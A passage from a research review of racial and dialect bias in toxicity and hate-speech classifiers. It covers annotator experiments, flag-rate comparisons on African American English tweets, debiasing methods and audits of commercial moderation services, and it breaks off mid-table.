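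None of this proves that annotators misread the dialect. Davidson's team found its tweets by searching for terms from HateBase, the list of slurs, so ordinary AAE without those words seldom got into the dataset. To isolate the annotators' effect, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three separate groups rated the same 1,351 tweets, and each group gave every tweet five ratings. The 110 people in the control group saw only the text. Another 143 also saw a note giving the tweet's likely dialect, and 81 saw a note giving the author's likely race.

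| Share of "yes" answers on AAE tweets | Control | Told the dialect | Told the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The drop on the first question was statistically significant in both groups, but the drop on the second was significant only among those who had been told the race.

This is the best evidence that labels depend on what annotators know about a dialect, but besides naming a dialect, the instructions stated that the reclaimed n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The race version also included sample tweets with the answers filled in. Some of the effect may therefore come from annotators doing as they were told. A team building a dataset may not mind, because it can put the same statement in its own guidelines. The researchers also suggest that some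 annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the annotators were white.

More seriously, the published results do not separate harmless AAE tweets from abusive ones, though the sample contained both. If the notes also made people lenient about real threats written in AAE, they would reduce over-flagging but leave people less protected from abuse.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, conclude from the experiment that a shortage of data can't fully explain the treatment of AAE, since AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data. They attribute part of the problem to what models learn from the labels.

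Relabelling is expensive, so others have tried to correct the model instead. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to teach a classifier to detect toxicity while penalising it for relying on signs of AAE. They report a substantial drop in false positives on AAE with little loss of performance elsewhere. It is hard to judge how much that loss matters, because performance is measured against the kind of labels that caused the problem.

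### What annotators believe

A second team led by Maarten Sap (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied which annotators rate AAE harshly. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, they had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were in AAE, five were hostile to Black people, and five merely contained swearing. Participants also answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for free speech and traditionalism.

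The higher people scored on the scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (r = −0.57). People who were more supportive of unrestricted speech (r = −0.47) or more conservative (r = −0.44) also tended to rate the posts as less racist.

The effects for AAE were tiny. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.09 with rating the AAE posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no attitude was significantly related to finding them offensive. Later papers often present the two findings as equally strong. An annotator with racist views is a far greater risk to the targets of anti-Black abuse than to people who write harmless AAE posts.

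A second experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes* was closer to ordinary dataset annotation, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, and the gap was wider for posts containing the reclaimed n-word. The AAE posts could contain swearing and slurs, unlike the five in the first experiment, so the result may partly reflect attitudes to vulgar language.

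Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the five AAE posts, although the researchers had predicted that they would. This result is a reason not to use an annotator's race as a stand-in for familiarity with the dialect or sympathy towards it.

Other datasets give some support to that warning. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four English datasets containing more than 205,000 individual judgements. Their statistical model estimates a baseline severity for each annotator and a baseline offensiveness for each post. Without those baselines, the harshness of a few annotators who happen to be over 60 can look like an effect of age.

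In two of the datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no demographic trait had a clear effect alone, but traits mattered in combination with each other or with the text. For example, older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. In a third dataset, women may have given higher ratings to posts with slurs about prostitution.

The results depend a good deal on method. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found that age and occupation did help to predict ratings in the same offensiveness dataset. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the personal baselines in their model explain why they found no such effect where earlier work had. Their model also deliberately shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect it leaves out may be small rather than absent.

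### Country and religion

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier work in which moral values and individual habits predicted safety ratings better than demographics did, though data on those values and habits is costly to collect. The paper's own analysis finds that culture matters even in datasets that were not designed to capture cultural disagreement.

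Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, measured that disagreement within one language. Their dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 posts, and the team collected 600 of them using hateful keywords suggested by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Each post was labelled by five people from each of those countries and five from the United States, out of 1,061 annotators in all. The majority label within each country became that country's label for the post.

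Labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of posts. Labels from Britain and Australia matched most often, on 83.7% of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. One post with a slur for Travellers was labelled hateful in every country except Australia. The researchers read 400 of the disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common source of disagreement, followed by personal bias on divisive topics.

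A comparison by Lee and colleagues shows that the cultural divide is smaller than the 56.2% figure suggests. They repeatedly formed pairs of five-person panels with the countries mixed at random, and those panels agreed on about 81% of posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries. Most of the disagreement between two countries would therefore occur between any two small panels. Culture does add some disagreement, especially for Singapore, whose agreement with South Africa was far lower than random mixing would produce.

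Even the Singapore result could be partly or entirely due to the recruitment platform rather than the country, because the researchers recruited Singaporeans through a different company from everyone else.

These differences also appear in models. The version of GPT-4 available in late 2023 matched American annotators' labels on 80.6% of posts and Singaporean annotators' labels on 74.7%. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, it matched 95.3% of American labels and 87.1% of Singaporean ones, so noisy Singaporean labels can't fully explain the gap. Naming the country in the prompt did not help.

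For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues recruited more widely, through a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. For the hate speech task, 484 people re-rated 300 examples from Dynahate, a dataset whose original annotators were mostly young, white and British. The researchers averaged each demographic group's ratings of each example and correlated the averages with Dynahate's labels and Perspective's scores.

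| Group | Ratings | Correlation with Dynahate labels | Correlation with Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in English-speaking countries | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Lived longest in African and Islamic countries | 234 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Jewish | 144 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Hindu | 109 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Christian | 1,080 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Buddhist | 69 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Muslim | 89 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

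Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with Western, white, educated and younger people. Their Dynahate results fit this conclusion fairly well, but their Perspective results fit it poorly, because white annotators had the lowest correlation with Perspective of any ethnic group (0.29).

The size of the gaps is doubtful because the groups gave very different numbers of ratings. People from English-speaking countries supplied about 13 ratings per example, while the 89 ratings from Muslims cover fewer than a third of the examples. An average of 13 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it tends to correlate better with other scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to the number of ratings averaged, the English-speaking group's 0.70 would fall to roughly 0.47 with one rating per example, not far above the Muslim figure of 0.42.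 The Muslim figure is still lower than those for Jewish and Hindu annotators, who also gave few ratings. The difference may therefore be real, but a study with enough Muslim annotators would have to confirm it.

Few datasets would support such a study. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists some that record annotators' religion, including IndoToxic2024, a dataset of Indonesian hate speech. Even when religion is recorded, the data can be misleading. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators in one dataset seemed unusually tolerant of posts full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. A disproportionate number of Hindus had happened to receive those posts and had tended to rate them as not hateful. A model trained on the data could wrongly learn to predict that Hindus in general tolerate such posts.

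### Hiring annotators from the affected community

If outsiders misjudge a community's speech, an obvious remedy is to have its members label it. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this in *ModelCitizens*. They recruited 828 Americans to label 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group mentioned and three outsiders rated each post. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

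When outsiders disagreed with annotators from the targeted group, they more often gave the harsher label, particularly on posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. On posts about Asians, they more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. Relying on outside annotators can therefore lead to over-flagging for some groups and under-protection for others. But some of the 27.5% disagreement is ordinary noise, since even randomly mixed panels of five disagreed on about 19% of posts in CREHate, and panels of three are noisier.

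Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same small language model on different sets of labels. Its accuracy was 75.2% with labels from group members, 72.3% with labels from outsiders and 74.9% with a majority vote of everyone. The test set had only 669 posts, so the gap between group members' labels and the majority vote is two posts. Group members' labels also served as the correct answers in the test, which favours the model trained on such labels. All three versions scored well above the untrained model's 64.3%. Collecting more labels for these kinds of posts seems to matter more than who supplies them, at least when half the annotators are group members.

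An earlier project generated the study's posts with a language model. The posts discuss minorities but are not samples of how minorities write, which limits how far the findings apply.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested the use of annotators from the affected communities on reclaimed slurs, where community knowledge ought to help most. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: the f-word used against gay men, the n-word, and the b-word used against women. Six to nine people labelled each slur, from a pool of 21 annotators from the LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities. Agreement varied with the question, and overall alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

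| Alpha for each question | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a derogatory use? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

These figures are low even for this field. Alpha in *ModelCitizens*, which combined members and outsiders, ranged from 0.30 to 0.47.

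Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One tweet used the b-word for women and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. Several posts used the f-slur in its British sense of "cigarette".

Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed differences that more context would not remove. A trans participant did not reclaim the f-word, a slur supposedly aimed at their own community, because they saw it as belonging to cisgender gay men. Another had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common than the n-word. Chance and colleagues conclude that in-group annotation alone cannot produce reliable labels for reclaimed language.

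That conclusion is sound for a dataset that needs one correct answer per post, but the numbers are not robust. The annotators came from professional networks for Black, queer and female researchers in AI, some spoke English as a second language, and none received training. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative. The study also had no outside annotators, so it can't show that members agree less than outsiders would, or that their labels are worse.

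Alpha can be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because chance agreement is then so high that a few dissenters can lower alpha to zero or below. This may be why alpha was −0.06 for the n-word when the author was an outsider, since most annotators may well have wanted the post reported.

The same annotators did provide evidence that Perspective over-flags posts. Chance and colleagues compared its identity-attack score for each post containing the n-word with the share of annotators who would report that post. The average gap was 0.14 when the annotators imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective's scores are not true probabilities, so the exact gaps mean little, but the difference between them suggests that Perspective scores Black users' posts as if outsiders had written them.

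### Modelling disagreement instead of averaging it

One view is that these low alphas are a reason to distrust the majority vote rather than the annotators. If a third of a community objects to a post, that disagreement is information about the community, and a dataset can preserve it by storing each annotator's answer. *Beyond Consensus* surveys models that learn from such data. Some predict how a particular person would answer, while others predict the distribution of answers.

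*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) tests whether a language model predicts an annotator's rating of a post better when it is given that person's demographic profile. The studies that Maurer and colleagues review differ on whether such profiles help. Demographics had only weak effects in their own analysis, which may partly explain the mixed results. In one of their datasets, the most consistent predictors were whether an annotator was "fine" with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed, and both answers are very close to the judgement the model is supposed to predict.

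Predicting how opinion within a group divides also requires more annotators than most datasets have. If three out of six annotators from a group object to a post, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group who would object runs from 12% to 88%. Maurer and colleagues propose spending the annotation budget selectively, for instance by having many women of different backgrounds label posts with slurs against women and having fewer people label uncontroversial posts.

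A platform still has to keep the post or remove it. If a model predicts how opinion on the post would divide, the platform must at least state its rule for deciding, such as removing anything that 30% of the targeted group would report, whereas with a majority vote the choice is built into the labels without being stated.

Adding more annotators cannot reveal who wrote a post if the post itself doesn't show it. The people in the slur study judged many posts differently depending on who they imagined had written them, much as the annotators in the 2019 experiment did when a note told them the author's likely race. A moderation system could also try to guess the author's identity, but Chance and colleagues reject that option because it would require tools that infer people's race and sexuality from their posts, and those tools could be used for surveillance as easily as for moderation.

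## Comparisons on real posts by dialect and author

The simplest check on a classifier trained on annotators' labels is to run it on ordinary posts from different groups and compare how often it flags them. Most of this work concerns African American English (AAE) on Twitter. Of the eight well-known toxic-speech datasets that Garg and colleagues tabulated, researchers had examined only four for racial bias, all four from Twitter.

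### Guessing a dialect from a neighbourhood

Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, so researchers have to infer it. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the dialect model that most of these studies use. They matched geolocated tweets to census figures for small areas, typically with 600 to 3,000 residents. For each Twitter user, they averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the areas the user tweeted from.

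The model assumes that there are four vocabularies, one per group, and that every word in a tweet comes from one of them. It goes through the words many times, reassigning each to a vocabulary k with a probability proportional to

(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α·π_uk) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction is large if the word is common in vocabulary k. N_wk is the number of times the word appears there, N_k is the total number of words there, V is the number of different words and β is a smoothing constant. The second fraction is large if many of the tweet's other words are assigned to k (N_mk out of N_m) or if group k makes up a large share of the residents in the author's neighbourhood (π_uk). Blodgett and colleagues set α to 10, so the neighbourhood counts for as much as ten words of text. A tweet in standard English from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still be classified as white-aligned.

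The results fit what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, 30 were more closely associated with the Black-aligned vocabulary. The habitual *be* was about 12 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones.

The model's ratings can be unreliable for single short tweets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) includes a sample in which the model rates "Smh" (shaking my head) as 90% AAE. The label also describes a tweet's language, not its author's race, since some AAE speakers are not Black.

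A worse problem for toxicity research is that the model works from vocabulary, which includes slurs and swear words. If a word is common in Black neighbourhoods and in tweets labelled abusive, it makes a tweet more likely to be both classed as AAE and flagged. Some of the measured gap could come from this overlap.

### Flag rates from five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained the same simple classifier, a logistic regression on words and short phrases, on five datasets to test whether the disparity was limited to one. Two were the Davidson and Founta datasets that Sap's team also studied. Jennifer Golbeck's team labelled the third for harassment, and Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy labelled the fourth for racism and sexism. Waseem had feminist and anti-racist activists label the fifth.

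To reduce errors in the dialect label, Davidson and colleagues kept only authors whose tweets averaged at least 80% Black-aligned or white-aligned language. That left 1.1 million Black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets, from which they drew repeated random samples. They repeated the comparison on tweets containing the reclaimed form of the n-word and, separately, on tweets containing the b-word used against women. The last three columns below show the Black-aligned rate divided by the white-aligned rate.

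| Training data and label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, n-word tweets | Ratio, b-word tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
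| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta: hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Across all tweets, every classifier put more Black-aligned than white-aligned tweets into these categories. The only exception was the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy data, which was more common for white-aligned tweets but rare for both groups. Using activist annotators did not prevent the disparity, since the classifier trained on their labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at twice the rate of white-aligned tweets.

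### Sorting by author

Researchers can avoid the dialect model by sorting posts by author. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. A classifier trained on the Founta data flagged 12.6% of the Black authors' tweets and 7.2% of the white authors'. The ratio of 1.7 is consistent with what Sap and colleagues had found on the same survey panel.

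In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by people with known public roles, namely drag queens and white nationalists. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens as more toxic than the white nationalists. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) cite related work by the same team and suggest that language like the drag queens' can be a way of coping with hostility.

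The drag queens' scores illustrate an error of register, because mock insults between friends contain many of the same words as real insults. A white nationalist can also write politely. But an account's average score doesn't measure Perspective's error rate. Most tweets by anyone, including white nationalists, may be mundane, and the averages don't show how many hateful tweets Perspective missed.

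### When a higher flag rate is not a higher error rate

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the groups' posts may differ in ways that ought to affect the score. Suppose a share h of a group's posts is harmful. Then

flag rate = h × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − h) × false-positive rate

A classifier with the same error rates for two groups can still flag one group's posts more often, if more of them are harmful. For example, a classifier that misses 20% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag 4.3% of a group's posts if 3% are harmful, and 9.8% if 10% are harmful. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because nobody had labelled their Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets for abuse.

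The formula can also be used to calculate how large a difference in real abuse would be needed to explain the gap. When the two Davidson rows in the table are added together, the classifier flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones. For the false-positive rates to be equal, about 15% of the Black-aligned tweets would have to be harmful, even if the classifier caught every harmful tweet and none of the white-aligned tweets were harmful. Real abuse alone is an implausible explanation, because 15% is about five times the upper estimate of 3% for Twitter as a whole.

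Differences in topic and swearing are much more plausible explanations. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the Founta tweets by topic and found that some topics were both disproportionately racialised and disproportionately labelled abusive. A classifier that learned to flag such topics would flag Black-aligned tweets more often, even if it had learned nothing about grammar.

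Whether flagging a post for swearing is an error can depend on the platform's rules. The Davidson dataset's "offensive" label covers a great deal of casual profanity. Flagging such posts would be correct on a platform that bans profanity, but many of the flags would be false positives on one that bans only abuse. Those false positives would disproportionately affect groups that swear more in friendly talk.

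### Swear words or grammar

The last two columns of the table are a first attempt to separate the causes, and most of the ratios are smaller there. For harassment in the Golbeck data, Black-aligned tweets were flagged 40% more often overall, but only about 10% more often when all the tweets contained one of the two words. The exception is hate in the Founta data, where the ratio rose to 2.7 for tweets with the b-word.

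Some of the shrinkage in the gap is uninformative because the Davidson classifier labelled more than 99% of tweets with the n-word as hateful or offensive in both groups, which left almost no room for a difference. It labelled White-aligned tweets with the word as hateful more often, and Black-aligned ones as offensive more often. That distinction is sensible, but a platform that removed both kinds would remove nearly all of these tweets.

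The n-word and the b-word can't explain most of the original disparity. The n-word appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. If the classifier flagged every such tweet, that would account for at most 3.5 percentage points, or about a quarter, of the 13.8-point gap between the groups in the Davidson data. The rest must come from other words (possibly including other profanity), topics, or features of the dialect.

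In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias Toward African American English*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers from BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained one on the Davidson data and the other on the Founta data. They then took 50,000 tweets that the dialect model rated at least 90% likely to be AAE and replaced swear words in about 6,000 of them with milder words of similar meaning.

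| Share of the roughly 6,000 tweets | Original | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson classifier: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson classifier: hate | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta classifier: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta classifier: hate | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Replacing the swear words removed at least a third of the flags, but both classifiers still flagged more than half of the edited tweets. Some of the remaining flags are due to imperfect editing. The researchers checked 50 tweets by hand and found that the replacement had removed all the swearing and kept the meaning in 78% of them. Other flags are classifier errors. Both classifiers flagged "Nah you my man bruh", which is friendly and contains no profanity.

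Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, repeated the swear-word test and broadly confirmed that swear words matter, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements.

Harris and colleagues also looked for four kinds of AAE grammar in the full set of 50,000 tweets, including the habitual *be* and double negatives. The Davidson classifier labeled 28.5% of all the tweets offensive, and between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each kind of grammar. The Founta classifier's rates for "abusive" also varied little, at 20% overall and between 20% and 22% for each kind.

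This comparison doesn't show that grammar is irrelevant, because the dialect model had already selected all 50,000 tweets as strongly AAE. Tweets with a habitual *be* were therefore compared with other AAE tweets, many of which must have had dialect features that the researchers' word list missed. Harris and colleagues also had no white-aligned tweets to edit in the same way, so their results do not show how much of the gap between dialects remains after the edits. A direct test would compare an AAE sentence with a standard English one of the same meaning, which requires constructed test sentences.

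### Interviews, film reviews and later tests

Arguments on Twitter aren't typical of how people use English, so Resende and colleagues added two kinds of speech: subtitles from 634 YouTube film reviews, each with a single speaker, and transcripts of interviews with Black speakers from several American cities and white speakers from central Ohio. They ran three toxicity models (Perspective, the open-source Detoxify, and a version of Detoxify meant to be less biased) and three tools that score a text's mood as positive or negative.

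The researchers counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech with more than 1,800 entries, rather than relying only on speakers' race or a dialect score. On Twitter, the top fifth of Perspective toxicity scores started at 0.25 for tweets without any of these expressions and at about 0.55 for tweets with at least one.

Resende's team then used regression to control for swearing, other word types and parts of speech. Perspective's scores still rose with the number of AAE expressions in all three settings, most steeply in the interviews. On Twitter, the coefficient for swearing was almost four times as large as that for AAE expressions (0.86 against 0.22). The "unbiased" Detoxify model showed no significant effect of AAE expressions on Twitter but did show one in both kinds of speech. Unlike Harris and colleagues, Resende's team found that leaving out utterances with swear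 words made no statistical difference.

A final test used pairs of utterances with very different scores but similar meanings, as measured by a language model. In 77% of the 243 interview pairs, the utterance with the worse score contained more AAE expressions, and in 12% it contained fewer. The tendency was much weaker for film reviews, at 48% and 37%. The researchers accepted pairs with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, where the maximum is 1, so many pairs were probably not close paraphrases.

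The dictionary of "AAE expressions" is a bigger weakness, because the white speakers from Ohio used slightly more of them per interview than the Black speakers did (480 against 434). Much of the list must be words common in everyone's speech, so a higher count may partly indicate a longer or more informal utterance. The interview result is therefore weak evidence about AAE, though it suggests that the toxicity models rate informal talk as more toxic.

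Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (November 2025) tested unitary/toxic-bert, an open model trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, on 10,000 tweets that the dialect model rated as AAE and 10,000 that it rated as white-aligned. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the white-aligned ones. At every threshold except the lowest and highest, toxic-bert flagged more of the AAE tweets.

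The figures Ghimire calls false-positive rates are actually flag rates, because the study assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and nobody had checked. The objection about differing content therefore applies in full. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, far below any commonly used threshold, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must have raised the average. This is more consistent with the model reacting to particular words than with it penalizing everything in the dialect.

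Toxic-bert is old by current standards, and its developers now recommend a successor. *NLP Bias and African American English* (Roy and Javed, 2025) made the same kind of comparison with newer language models, GPT-OSS and Gemma, but tested whether they misclassified the mood of AAE tweets. A model could pass that test and still wrongly flag AAE posts under a moderation policy.

### Correcting the model or correcting the labels

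Researchers have tried several remedies on these Twitter datasets, all with models much older than today's guard models. Zhou and colleagues compared remedies on the Founta data using RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT.

One method trains a temporary second model alongside the main one, with only the dialect probabilities as input. The temporary model learns whatever dialect alone can predict, which should leave the main model to learn from other features. Two more methods discard two-thirds of the training tweets. AFLite removes those that simple classifiers classify correctly too easily, and the other method keeps only the tweets that are hard for the main model to learn.

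The last remedy changes the labels. The researchers had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. They relabelled a tweet as harmless if the annotators had labelled it toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

| Method | False-positive rate on AAE | F1, all dialects | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
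|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 0.923 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Throwaway dialect model | 16.1% | 0.923 | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 0.919 | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Hard examples only | 13.7% | 0.926 | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 0.916 | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling worked best, cutting false positives on AAE by a quarter and narrowing the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Training on hard examples also reduced false positives but barely changed that gap. The fairness gains from Xia and colleagues' adversarial training were also small, according to Zhou and colleagues.

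The effect on detection is harder to judge. F1 fell slightly after relabelling, but the test used the annotators' original labels, the same problem as with Xia's method. The F1 score also combines all dialects, so it can't show whether the model missed more abuse in AAE. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and can produce toxic text.

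Training a model to rely less on swear words reduces its overall performance more clearly. The ordinary classifier flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained a swear word. This training lowered that share to 44%, but it also lowered F1 on all tweets from 0.92 to 0.86.

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that rechecks flagged tweets likely to be in AAE. A general classifier first processes every tweet. If it flags one that a dialect model rates at least 60% likely to be AAE, a second classifier with extra training on AAE makes the final decision. Because the second classifier can remove flags but not add them, the system can't have more false positives or fewer misses on AAE tweets than its general classifier would have alone.

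| Test data | False-positive rate on AAE | Miss rate on AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8% → 26.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Founta | 22.9% → 18.3% | 0.1% → 1.6% |
| Four datasets, any toxicity | 30.0% → 27.7% | 0.8% → 1.6% |
| Three datasets, hate only | 3.5% → 0.8% | 52.4% → 79.5% |

The improvements in the first two rows are based on very few harmless tweets. Annotators labelled nearly every AAE tweet toxic, which left about 13 harmless ones in the Davidson test set and 17 in the Founta set. In each set, false positives fell by less than one tweet, averaged over ten runs. The general classifier's very low miss rates on AAE tweets don't show that it is accurate either, since flagging every tweet would miss no toxic ones.

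The most worrying result is in the last row, where the ensemble missed four-fifths of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, up from about half, while F1 for the whole test set hardly changed (0.522 to 0.516). Labels for hate were inconsistent across the datasets, so the ensemble may have been right about some of these tweets. Halevy and colleagues read 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble had apparently misclassified and attributed six of the errors to the annotators.

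They also found three abusive tweets that the dialect model had wrongly classified as AAE. One told Haitians to kill themselves, and another mocked Black television viewers by imitating the dialect. The general classifier flagged both, but the specialist classifier did not.

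## Controlled tests of commercial services and language-model moderators

Real posts from two groups differ in topic, tone and swearing as well as in dialect. A controlled test removes those differences by changing one feature of a sentence and keeping the rest fixed. If a moderator passes "I am a straight man" and flags "I am a gay man", the word "gay" must be the reason. Researchers have varied the group a sentence mentions, what they tell the moderator about the author, and the purpose of using a slur. Dialect is harder to vary, because rewriting a sentence in another dialect can also change its tone or meaning. Two large audits of commercial services in 2025 did not try to vary dialect.

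### Identity terms and the first test sentences

The sentence "I am a gay man" comes from an early Jigsaw model. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe how classifiers trained on 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave it an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives

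P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") ≈ 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives roughly 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "Muslim" and 12% for "white". A model that treated "gay" as a warning sign was therefore right more often than not. There were also few examples to correct it, since only about 130 comments contained "Muslim".

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into fixed templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". This produced 77,000 short examples, half of them toxic. They then added up how far each term's false-positive rate (FPRₜ) lay from the overall rate:

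Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

They did the same for miss rates. Both sums are zero if the model makes each kind of error equally often for every term.

As a remedy, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. The average AUC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The gain is modest, but the method is cheap because nobody has to label the new passages.

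In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) extended the approach from identity terms to the ways people use language. They wrote functional tests for 29 abilities, chosen from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Some of the tests are harmless sentences that share words with hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it or a sentence that uses a slur its targets have reclaimed. Perspective failed fewer of these tests than the openly available models, but it struggled with reclaimed slurs, negation and replies that oppose hate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) left out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalent.

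### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services had fixed these faults. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They used four English datasets in which roughly half the texts were harmful. Civil Comments contains long comments, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus) focuses on implied stereotypes. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written texts, many of them hateful but without slurs.

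Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
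| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
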